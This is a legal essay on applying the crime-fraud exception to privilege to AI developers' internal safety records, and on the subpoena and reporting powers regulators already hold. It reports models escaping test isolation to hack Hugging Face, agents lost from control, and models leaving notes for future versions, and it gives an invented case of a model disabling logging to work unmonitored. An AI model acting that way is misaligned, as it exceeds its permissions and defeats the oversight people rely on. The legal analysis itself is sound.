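# The crime-fraud exception to legal privilege as a model for compelling AI developers' internal safety communications

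## Legal privilege, its fraud exception and the question about AI safety communications

Legal privilege is the right to withhold certain confidential communications with lawyers from courts, opponents and regulators. It belongs to the client, which may be a person or a company, and the client can insist on it even when the withheld communication would decide the case. The main limit is the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover a communication that furthers a crime, a fraud or a comparable wrong. English courts call this the iniquity exception.

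Companies that develop advanced AI models write a lot in private about what those models might do wrong. They record test scores and accidents, staff argue over whether a model is fit to release, and lawyers advise on who might sue. These records would help a regulator judge the model or the people in charge of it, but the company has reasons, some better than others, to keep them private. The crime-fraud exception is a long-established rule for deciding when outsiders may read what people wrote in confidence, so it is a natural candidate for deciding when they may read AI safety records.

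### What privilege covers, and why

English law has two kinds of legal privilege. One of them, legal advice privilege, covers communications between a client and its lawyers, acting as lawyers, for giving or getting legal advice, even if no lawsuit is expected. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Prudential plc and another) v Special Commissioner* (2013), a dispute over a tax inspector's demand for documents, Lord Neuberger took legal advice to mean advice about the client's "rights, liabilities, obligations or remedies". Getting such advice must be the dominant purpose of the communication, but judges read "legal advice" broadly. *When will a claim to privilege be defeated by underhand conduct?*, a note by the law firm Travers Smith, summarises the Court of Appeal's 2024 ruling in *Al Sadeq v Dechert*, which extends the term to advice on what a client should do in a legal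 setting and to investigative work such as interviewing witnesses.

Litigation privilege can cover communications with outsiders such as insurers. The UK Human Rights Blog (2018) gives three conditions for it: litigation is in progress or contemplated, conducting it is the sole or dominant purpose of the communication, and the proceedings are adversarial, not investigative. The last condition can exclude documents prepared for an official inquiry. When the Bank of England wanted to withhold papers it had prepared for the Bingham Inquiry into its supervision of a failed bank, it relied on legal advice privilege and did not claim litigation privilege.

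Attorney-client privilege, the rough American equivalent of legal advice privilege, has a traditional eight-part definition, which Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia repeated in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* in October 2025. When a client seeks legal advice from a professional legal adviser acting in that role, the privilege covers communications that relate to that purpose and that the client makes in confidence. The client may keep them secret permanently, whether the demand for disclosure falls on the client or the lawyer, unless the client waives the protection. Whoever claims the privilege must prove that it applies.

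The nearest American counterpart to litigation privilege is the weaker work-product protection, which covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), an opponent can get ordinary work product by showing a substantial need for it and no way of obtaining the equivalent without undue hardship. To get a lawyer's own impressions and opinions, the opponent must make a far stronger showing, and the Court left open whether any showing would be enough.

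The argument for legal privilege is that clients who fear exposure will withhold facts their lawyers need to advise them well. For companies, the argument adds that frank talk with lawyers makes them more likely to obey the law. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that modern corporations face a mass of regulation, much of it far from intuitive, and constantly consult lawyers to find out how to comply. The Privy Council reasoned similarly in *Jardine Strategic Limited v Oasis Investments II Master Fund Ltd* (2025), an appeal from Bermuda in which it refused to let shareholders see a company's legal advice. It held that directors have to balance the interests of shareholders, the workforce and others, and that even a possibility of later disclosure would discourage the candid advice they need.

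Nobody seems to know how often clients are candid only because of privilege. Lord Scott, in the House of Lords' *Three Rivers District Council and Others v. Governor and Company* (2005), conceded that in very many cases clients would tell their lawyers everything anyway. Lord Sumption, in the *Prudential* case, thought it impossible to say how often. In *Upjohn*, the American government argued that the risk of liability gives companies enough reason to consult lawyers even without privilege. The Court replied that the resulting investigations would be shallower, and that the government's argument would also do away with privilege for individuals. The second reply is a good one. The first is probably right, but it is a guess about how companies would behave, and the Court offered no evidence for it. An AI developer that predicts its staff will stop writing things down if regulators can read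 them is making the same kind of guess.

### *Upjohn* and the difference between a fact and a communication

In January 1976, accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, found that the subsidiary had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a questionnaire to the company's managers abroad. He and outside lawyers then interviewed those managers and about 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn voluntarily reported certain payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and sent a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS promptly began an investigation and issued a summons for the questionnaires and the interview notes. Upjohn refused to hand them over.

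A federal appeals court sided largely with the government. It reasoned that only the "control group", the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice, could speak for the company, and that a wider privilege would create a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because middle-ranking and junior employees can create serious legal trouble for a company and are often the ones who know what happened, so a lawyer who cannot talk to them in confidence cannot advise properly. English law is narrower. According to Travers Smith, legal advice privilege still covers only the lawyers' exchanges with representatives the client has assigned to get the advice. An engineer's answers to the company's lawyer might therefore be privileged in California but, unless litigation was contemplated, not in London.

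The Court answered the worry about a zone of silence by holding that privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, a distinction that matters a good deal for safety records. The tax authority could ask a manager whether he had paid an official, but not what he had written to Thomas, and the manager could not refuse to answer just because Thomas already knew. Upjohn had given the authority a list of the people its lawyers had spoken to, and agents had interviewed about 25 of them. Reading the lawyers' file would have been more convenient, but the Court did not think this justified overriding the privilege.

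Litigants still read too much into *Upjohn*'s statement about facts. In a September 2025 Colorado case, a former deputy sheriff alleged that her employer had failed to accommodate her hearing disability. She cited the statement in seeking the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) treats this as a familiar mistake. She could question anyone who knew the facts, but the statement did not entitle her to a lawyer's notes just because they contained facts. The right to ask about facts also helps only an investigator who knows roughly what to ask and can find someone who remembers. If lawyers wrote the only orderly account of an episode, the facts may be hard to get even though privilege does not protect them.

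A regulator has no more right to privileged papers than a private opponent does. The demand in *Upjohn* came from a regulator, and it failed. In Britain, the House of Lords held in 2002 that a tax inspector's statutory notice could not reach privileged advice, because a statute overrides privilege only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. A legislature that wanted AI regulators to see privileged papers would have to make that clear.

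### The exception in outline

The founding English case is *Regina v Cox and Railton*, from 1884. Cox and Railton were partners, and a creditor had won a judgment that threatened Railton's property. They asked a solicitor how to prevent the seizure. He told them that Railton could not transfer the property to Cox by a bill of sale because the two were partners. Railton asked who knew of the partnership and was told that only the two of them, the solicitor and his clerks did. A bill of sale to Cox then appeared, along with a dissolution of the partnership backdated to before the sale. When Cox and Railton were tried for conspiracy to defraud, the judge let the prosecution call the solicitor as a witness.

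Mr Justice Stephen, for the appeal court, held that the conversation had never been privileged, although the solicitor knew nothing of the plan. Otherwise, he reasoned, someone intending murder could safely take legal advice on how to get away with it. Privilege exists so that clients can seek professional legal help, and a communication that furthers a criminal purpose, as Cox and Railton's did, does not "come into the ordinary scope of professional employment". English judges still take this view. According to Travers Smith's summary of *Al Sadeq*, abuse of the lawyer-client relationship prevents privilege from arising, so the exception does not remove privilege from a document that had it.

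American judges tend to describe privilege as a protection that the client can lose. In *Clark v. United States* (1933), Justice Cardozo wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that privilege "takes flight if the relation is abused". A client who consults a lawyer for help in committing a fraud "must let the truth be told", even if the lawyer is innocent. The judge must see some evidence for the accusation before setting privilege aside. Later courts have had to work out which wrongs the exception covers, how closely the communication must be tied to them, how much evidence is enough and who reviews the documents first.

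Under either description, the exception depends on what the client was using the lawyer for, not on how serious the harm was or how valuable the evidence would be. In *Cox and Railton*, an attempt to cheat one creditor was enough. In *R v Derby Magistrates' Court*, which Lord Sumption discussed in *Prudential*, the House of Lords refused to override privilege even if the withheld material was likely to help clear a man charged with murder. Nobody had misused the lawyer's services in that case, and English judges do not weigh privilege against competing public interests case by case.

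### Five kinds of safety communication

An internal safety communication is any record within an AI developer about the risks of its models. The law treats some of these records very differently from others. The example of Marlow, an invented company that plans to release a new model on 1 June, helps to show the differences.

| Kind | Marlow's example | Mostly fact or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 4 May: the evaluation team records that the model broke into a simulated power company's network in 31 of 200 attempts. The previous model managed four. | Fact |
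| Incident report | 9 May: an engineer reports that the model, set to tidy some code during a staff trial, switched off a logging tool and worked unrecorded for six hours. | Fact |
| Staff warning | 12 May: a researcher emails the head of research that the planned monitoring would miss such behaviour after release, and asks for a delay. | Both |
| Deliberation about release | 18 May: in a minuted meeting, five executives weigh an eight-week delay against a launch on time with some hacking skills restricted. They choose to launch. | Judgement |
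| Legal advice on risk | 20 May: the general counsel writes a memo on whether Marlow must report the 9 May incident, and what it might owe if a customer used the model in an attack. | Legal judgement, on facts from the other four |

The minutes of 18 May mostly record safety deliberation, meaning the weighing of risks and options as distinct from the facts under discussion, and the researcher's email contains some too. Only the memo of 20 May looks privileged at first glance. Whether the other documents are privileged depends on who asked for them and why. An incident report is more likely to be privileged if a lawyer requested it because a lawsuit was expected than if an engineer filed it as routine. *Upjohn*'s distinction between communications and facts applies to all of these documents. If the general counsel's memo repeats the figure of 31 in 200, a regulator may be unable to demand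 the memo but still be entitled to ask the evaluation team for the score.

### Two questions

One question is when, under current law, the crime-fraud exception reaches a developer's privileged safety communications. For Marlow, these are the memo of 20 May and anything else its lawyers have brought under privilege. The exception only removes the privilege objection to a demand for documents that a court, an opponent or a regulator can already make. It does not give anyone a new power to demand them.

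The other question, about design, is whether a legislature should copy the exception's structure when deciding when safety communications should be compellable, meaning open to a legally enforceable demand. That structure requires a showing of wrongdoing, a link between the wrongdoing and the communication, and a judge to decide whether both are present. The question covers safety communications of any kind, including the minutes and the researcher's email, and it remains open even if a developer's papers fall wholly outside the existing exception.

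*Clark* is a precedent for extending the crime-fraud exception beyond lawyers, because it concerned jurors. Genevieve Clark got onto the jury in a fraud trial by hiding that she had once worked, for about two weeks, for the defendant's company. She held out alone for acquittal, at times with her hands over her ears, and the jury could not agree. The government prosecuted her for contempt and offered evidence of what she had done in the jury room. Justice Cardozo assumed that jurors have a privilege, since fear of publicity might stifle debate, and set its limits by analogy with the privilege of a lawyer's client. That privilege lasts until someone abuses the relationship, and ends when a judge is satisfied of the abuse. This had proved "a workable technique" for lawyers, so the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to jurors. Cardozo thought the chance that a timid juror would now keep quiet was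 too remote to matter.

That last step does not carry over easily to a company, because a juror serves only once, while a safety researcher writes awkward emails every month to the people who decide on promotions. Cardozo was also asking when an existing protection should end, and most of Marlow's papers have no comparable protection. Baroness Hale acknowledged in *Three Rivers* that the need for candour may be just as great in other confidential dealings that privilege does not cover. In *Prudential*, the majority of the UK Supreme Court declined to extend privilege even to accountants giving the same tax advice as lawyers.

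Applying the crime-fraud exception's test to unprivileged papers could leave a regulator worse off. The inspector in *Prudential* needed a reasonable opinion that the documents might contain information relevant to a tax liability, and the consent of independent tax commissioners, but he did not have to show that anyone had done wrong. A safety regulator with a similar power could ask for Marlow's minutes of 18 May because they bear on the model's risks, whereas under a power modelled on the crime-fraud exception it would first need evidence of wrongdoing by Marlow. The exception is useful as a model only where some protection already blocks the regulator, either legal privilege or a new shield that a legislature creates so that staff will speak freely.

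## What regulators can already demand from AI developers

To read the email in which Marlow's researcher criticised the planned monitoring, or the minutes of the decision to launch, a regulator needs a statute that lets it demand documents and a subject of inquiry that the statute covers. It does not need the crime-fraud exception, because neither document looks privileged. In the United States, both requirements are easy to meet. Between June and October 2026, state and federal officials sent OpenAI four large demands for documents without first having to prove that it had broken any law.

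### The test for an administrative subpoena

An administrative subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony that a government agency issues without first going to a judge. The U.S. Supreme Court set the usual limits on these demands in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition and consumer protection law, had ordered a group of salt producers to stop restraining trade, and a court had upheld the order with some changes. The FTC later told the producers to report in detail on how they were complying. They objected that the FTC had not accused them of a violation and was looking for one.

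Justice Jackson answered that a court needs a dispute before it can call for evidence, but an agency is more like a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. Even "official curiosity" would have been reason enough to ask. The inquiry must still be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. Companies can also object to the burden, but in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) a federal appeals court expected a company to show that compliance would seriously disrupt its normal business.

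Suppose Marlow has advertised that its monitoring catches models that misbehave, and the FTC wants to check. The FTC has the authority to investigate because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false claim about a safety feature could deceive them. A demand for all records from 1 April to 1 June about the new model's monitoring is definite enough, since Marlow's staff would know what to search for, though a demand for everything the company has ever written about safety might not be. The incident report of 9 May and the researcher's email are plainly relevant to whether the advertisement was true, and the minutes are relevant to what the executives knew. Producing two months of records about one product would not be a great burden for a company like Marlow. The FTC would get all three documents without having to show that Marlow had lied.

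Some statutes set their own threshold, such as a reason to believe that someone has broken the law, which is far less than proof. State courts have their own case law on subpoenas, but California's is close to the federal test because the state's supreme court adopted much of *Morton Salt*'s reasoning in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961).

An administrative subpoena is weaker in practice than it seems. If the company refuses to comply, the agency usually has to ask a court to order production, and the company can raise its objections there before it faces any penalty. A company with good lawyers can prolong this process considerably.

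### Four demands on OpenAI in 2026

A coalition of states served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June, days after the company had filed confidentially to go public. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) put the number of state attorneys general at 42. The information they wanted included advertising, health data, minors, company policies and "model sycophancy", the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, according to a Wall Street Journal list quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

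The other three demands followed a security incident in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some experimental models when the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They told the company to stop certain hacking evaluations until it could run them responsibly, warned it to preserve its records, and asked it to protect whistleblowers, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Alabama, one of the fifteen, issued its own subpoena on 20 August.

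California followed on 30 September with an investigative subpoena to OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of a continuing investigation into incidents that resulted from the operations of OpenAI and its models. The state had not yet reached a conclusion about liability. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes a statement in which Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models should be held legally accountable, and that his office was trying to determine whether OpenAI had failed to do so.

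On 14 October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson has since confirmed the subpoenas. Capelouto and Gold (2026) had already reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry extended to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An investigator can therefore look for a developer's correspondence with outside testers in both the developer's files and the testers' files.

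Alabama and the FTC both rely on consumer protection law, which long predates these models. The laws are an awkward fit because they cover unfair or deceptive business practices, and AI safety is a wider subject. But a developer that sells a product and publicly claims to be careful gives a consumer protection agency a reason to ask whether that claim is true.

### Alabama's sixteen requests

The Alabama Attorney General's Office published in full its subpoena to OpenAI, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). Eight of the sixteen requests concern the July intrusion. They cover the staff involved, the systems the models touched, how OpenAI found out, its safety measures, the unreleased model, any resulting harm, and all related documents. Four more cover other incidents, including any unauthorised access to a computer system and any case of a model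 leaving notes for future versions of itself. Alabama also requests materials on OpenAI's hacking evaluations and its policies for testing models safely, including any concerns that it lacked such policies.

The remaining two requests require OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern or complaint about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce all documents relating to those concerns. A similar subpoena to Marlow would cover the researcher's email and the incident report, and very probably the minutes.

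OpenAI would have fair objections under *Morton Salt*. As The Next Web points out, none of the requests mentions consumers in Alabama, so the company could ask why the state's deceptive trade practices law covers a break-in at another AI company. The state would presumably reply that its residents use OpenAI's products and may have relied on what the company said about safety. The request for names has no date limit, and the subpoena treats a document as related to a subject if it is relevant in any way. A judge might well narrow the subpoena's scope, perhaps to tests of recent models. OpenAI would fail, however, if it objected that Alabama has not yet proved anything. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, already accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight", yet it gives the investigation's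 purpose as discovering whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law.

The subpoena allows OpenAI to withhold documents only on grounds of privilege. Someone must swear in an affidavit that OpenAI has withheld nothing else, so it can't hold back documents because they contain trade secrets or would be embarrassing, although a company could still raise confidentiality with a court. For each document or passage it withholds, OpenAI must state the privilege and its basis, along with the document's type, date, subject, authors and recipients, in enough detail for the state to assess the claim. If blacking out part of a document would protect the privileged material, OpenAI must hand over the rest.

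A list like this, known as a privilege log, itself reveals information. Marlow's log would show that the general counsel wrote a memo on 20 May about reporting duties, eleven days after the incident and twelve days before launch. The state could not read the memo, but it would know that the company had been thinking about whether to report.

With the names of OpenAI's worried employees, Alabama could question them directly, as the tax authority did with the people on Upjohn's list. The Next Web thinks the request for names fits with the fifteen states' demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. It fits only in part, because it also makes the company compile a list of its internal critics, and some staff may prefer to keep quiet about future concerns.

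OpenAI had until 14 September to answer Alabama's subpoena. On 18 September, the state's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said the company had not turned over everything the state wanted (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). The subpoena contains no penalty for refusing, so Alabama would have to use other legal provisions, and probably go to a judge, to compel OpenAI to comply.

California made a similar complaint when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If that is right, the state got hardly any internal safety communications in the six and a half weeks after its September subpoena. But this is one side's account, and it does not show that privilege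 was the obstacle, since a company may also redact documents for security or commercial reasons. If a company withholds unprivileged documents, the remedy is a court order to comply, and a new exception to privilege would add nothing.

### Reporting duties that need no subpoena

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the act as enacted, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large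 developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does tampering with or theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

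It is unclear whether Marlow's incident of 9 May qualifies. Nobody was hurt, so Marlow would have to report it only if switching off the logging tool was a deceptive technique and demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious lawyer would tell the company to report by 24 May, but a less cautious one could write a defensible memo arguing that it need not, and the memo would probably be privileged. Even if Marlow did report, it could withhold the email and the minutes and give only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model.

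New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's statute more closely. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, so Marlow would have had to decide by about 12 May. A deadline this short lets a regulator step in before a launch, but it also means that the first report may contain little beyond the fact that an incident occurred.

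The European Union's AI Act goes further because it combines reporting with a power to demand documents. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical and safety documentation that the Act makes providers keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, but it need not allege a breach. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks. The provider may have to give access to the model, including its source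 code. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026.

| Law | What the developer must report or produce | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Provision on privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; normally every three months for summaries | $1 million per violation, for large developers | No override |
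| RAISE Act, as amended | Safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No override |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents; documents and information on request; access to the model | Without undue delay for incidents; the Commission sets the date for requests | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in Articles 91 and 92; EU case law applies |

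Neither American statute overrides privilege, so Marlow would have to report a qualifying incident but would not have to attach its lawyers' advice. EU law may give the company less protection. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has recognised privilege for advice from independent lawyers but not for advice from in-house lawyers, most recently in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). If the same rule applies to requests under the AI Act, the Commission could demand Marlow's memo of 20 May simply because the general counsel is an employee.

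The federal government could still override the two state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding the two laws would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The safety framework that OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House in the autumn of 2026 is nonbinding, as Duball reports, and does not change state law. Depending on its wording, even a federal statute that overrode state AI laws might still allow subpoenas like Alabama's, which rest on general consumer protection law.

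### Privilege against English regulators

A regulator in England has argued for a general exemption from privilege and lost. The background to that case is *R (Morgan Grenfell & Co Ltd) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax*, a 2002 House of Lords decision on a tax inspector's notice. A bank had marketed a tax avoidance scheme, and the inspector wanted the legal advice it had received on whether the scheme would work. Lord Hoffmann regarded privilege as a fundamental right, so the inspector's generally worded power did not override it.

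Lord Hoffmann also made a remark that regulators found useful. It concerned an older case, *Parry-Jones v Law Society*, in which the solicitors' professional body had inspected a solicitor's client files. He suggested that the inspection might not have infringed the clients' privilege, or might have done so only technically, because the Law Society could use what it read only to check on the solicitor.

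The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, tried to turn that remark into a rule. While investigating an audit of the retailer Sports Direct, it demanded documents from the company, which was not itself under investigation. Sports Direct withheld some of them as privileged. The FRC argued that a regulator does not really infringe a client's privilege when it reads the client's papers in confidence to investigate someone else, and the High Court agreed in 2018.

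In *Sports Direct International plc v Financial Reporting Council* (2020), the Court of Appeal reversed that part of the decision. It found no exemption for regulators in either of the earlier cases. Unless a statute overrides the privilege, a client can refuse to hand over privileged documents, however carefully the regulator promises to handle them. The court did agree with the FRC on a smaller point, that existing documents do not become privileged just because someone attaches them to an email to a lawyer. If Marlow's general counsel received the test results of 4 May as an attachment, a regulator could still demand them.

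Under the Court of Appeal's ruling, an AI regulator cannot gain the right to read a developer's legal advice by promising not to use it against the developer. A legislature could grant that right and limit how the advice is used in penalties or lawsuits.

### Where the powers run out

A subpoena is useful only once somebody knows there is something to ask about. Alabama took the wording of several requests from OpenAI's blog post and a Reuters report, and defined the July intrusion by reference to what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. It would have had nothing to cite if the incident had stayed inside the company. According to the fifteen states' letter, as The Next Web describes it, OpenAI worked out that its products were responsible only after Hugging Face had found the intrusion and gone to the FBI.

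*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, while publicly disclosing 27. The gap suggests that an investigation can uncover far more than a company volunteers. It does not prove that OpenAI broke a reporting duty, because incidents that injured nobody may well fall outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. A lower threshold for mandatory reports would alert regulators to such incidents sooner, without anyone having to show wrongdoing by the company.

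The other gap is privileged material, which better reporting would not cover. After the July intrusion, OpenAI said it was conducting a review with external advisors and would share a technical report with the authorities. A finished report leaves out drafts, interview notes and arguments about who was to blame, which may be what an investigator most wants. If a company's lawyers commission and run such a review, much of that material could be privileged, even though the engineers' original logs and emails are not.

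## When an internal safety communication becomes privileged

A company cannot make a safety record privileged just by copying a lawyer on it. But lawyers at AI developers take part in a lot of safety work, and many of the documents from that work mix engineering with legal advice. A judge decides whether such a document is privileged mainly by looking at why its author wrote it, and also at who was writing to whom.

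### The purpose of a mixed document

Most American courts use a primary purpose test, according to *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke). A communication is privileged only if the judge finds that the legal reasons for it outweigh the business reasons. Federal appeals courts word the test differently from one another, which can matter in a close case. The court that covers New York looks for the "predominant" purpose. The one that covers California adopted a primary purpose test in *In re Grand Jury* (2021), a dispute over tax papers.

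The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. grants privilege more readily. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a military contractor had investigated alleged fraud under a compliance programme that defence regulations required. A trial judge ordered the company to hand over the file because it would have investigated even if it hadn't needed legal advice. The appeals court reversed, holding that obtaining legal advice only had to be "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court took up *In re Grand Jury* to settle which test applies, heard argument in January 2023, and dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it.

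Suppose Marlow's memo of 20 May had four pages on reporting duties and six on how customers and journalists would react to the incident. A judge in Washington would probably let the company withhold it. A judge in New York might decide it was mainly about public relations and protect only the legal passages. California's state courts follow *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009) and look at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client, not of each message. That test probably helps a general counsel whose job is mostly legal advice.

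The Court of Appeal confirmed the English dominant purpose test for legal advice privilege in *R (Jet2.com Ltd) v Civil Aviation Authority* (2020). The Authority, which regulates British aviation, had publicly criticised the airline Jet2 for not joining a scheme for passengers' complaints. Jet2 sought in court the drafts of a letter the Authority had sent it and internal emails about them. Officials had sent drafts to in-house lawyers and other colleagues at the same time. The court held that an email was not privileged if the official mainly wanted the colleagues' views, even if he or she also wanted the lawyer's advice. A lawyer's reply that gave legal advice would almost certainly still be privileged.

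The court took the same approach to meetings. If Marlow's general counsel had sat in on the executives' meeting of 18 May, the company could black out any legal advice in the minutes, but the argument over an eight-week delay would stay readable because the executives were making a business decision.

### Who counts as the client, and who as the lawyer

The narrow English rule on which employees' exchanges with lawyers are privileged comes from *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), a Court of Appeal decision that arose from the Bingham Inquiry into the failed bank BCCI. The Bank of England had set up a unit of three officials to deal with the inquiry and with the Bank's solicitors. BCCI's creditors later sued the Bank of England and asked for papers that its other employees had prepared for the inquiry. The court held that the solicitors' client was the unit, not the Bank as a whole, so legal advice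 privilege did not cover what other employees had written, even if they had written it for the solicitors to read.

The rule is awkward for a large company for the reason the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Upjohn*, as the Court of Appeal acknowledged in *SFO v ENRC* (2018). ENRC, a mining group, had received a whistleblower's allegations of corruption and hired lawyers, who interviewed employees and others. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery in Britain, wanted the interview notes. The court said that it would have departed from *Three Rivers (No 5)* if it could, but that only the UK Supreme Court had that power.

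ENRC could still withhold the notes under litigation privilege. The High Court had ruled that the company did not yet reasonably expect a prosecution when its lawyers did the interviews. The Court of Appeal disagreed, even though the SFO did not open a formal criminal investigation until later. It also held that the privilege covers legal work meant to avoid a prosecution as well as work meant to defend against one.

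An AI developer in London would thus have a stronger claim to privilege after a serious incident than after a minor one. If its model had broken into another company's systems, the developer could plausibly say that it expected a prosecution or a lawsuit, and its lawyers' interviews with engineers might be privileged. Marlow's incident of 9 May harmed nobody outside the company, so the same claim would be weak.

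Unlike English law, which defines the client narrowly, EU competition law limits which lawyers' communications can be privileged. In 2003 European Commission officials inspected the British premises of Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros, both chemical companies, and copied two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and had to follow its rules on independence. In *Akzo Nobel*, the EU's Court of Justice nevertheless held that the emails were not privileged, because an employee depends on the employer and cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer. *AM&S* (1982) also limits the protection to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. If that limit applied to AI developers, an American company could lose protection for its Californian law firm's advice too.

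Staff may also put legal questions to an AI model before they ask a lawyer. In 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that a criminal defendant named Heppner had no privilege over exchanges with Anthropic's Claude on how to defend the case, partly because no lawyer had told Heppner to consult Claude. The law firm O'Melveny describes about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, Rakoff suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had directed the work, because Claude might then count as the lawyer's agent. An engineer at Marlow who asked a chatbot whether the incident was reportable would therefore probably have created a document that a regulator could demand.

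### The order on OpenAI's Slack messages

In a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, federal Magistrate Judge Ona Wang applied the purpose test to the company's internal messages, some of them about safety. OpenAI claimed privilege over emails, a spreadsheet and Slack messages, and the plaintiffs, a group of authors and news publishers, disputed those claims. On 1 October 2025, Wang rejected the claims for most of the documents (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025).

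OpenAI argued that a Slack channel was privileged because its general counsel had ordered it created specifically for legal advice on copyright and products. The judge reviewed the messages one by one, as she would have done with emails, and found that some were privileged and several were not, according to Favro in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*.

The company also lost most of its claims over Slack messages about "model safety and training". In some, employees talked about not following legal advice, and in others they asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, but they didn't say what the advice or the question was. These messages revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had to produce them. The judge did let the company withhold passages that recorded its lawyers' earlier advice, including their legal concerns about model safety and training.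 By this reasoning, privilege may not cover the messages that a company would least like to show a regulator. If a Marlow engineer suggested on Slack that the team ignore the lawyers, a regulator could read the suggestion, but not a colleague's summary of what the lawyers had said.

Lawyers were also among the ten people in a Slack conversation about deleting material from Library Genesis, a pirate library from which OpenAI had taken books to train its models. OpenAI withheld the whole conversation. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that "counsel does not once weigh in". The only contribution from a lawyer was Jason Kwon's renaming of the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". The judge held that a title is not privileged unless it reveals privileged information by itself. In a later dispute over why the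 company had deleted the data, OpenAI (2025) said that the plaintiffs had learned who was involved and when and how it happened, but that the reasons remained privileged.
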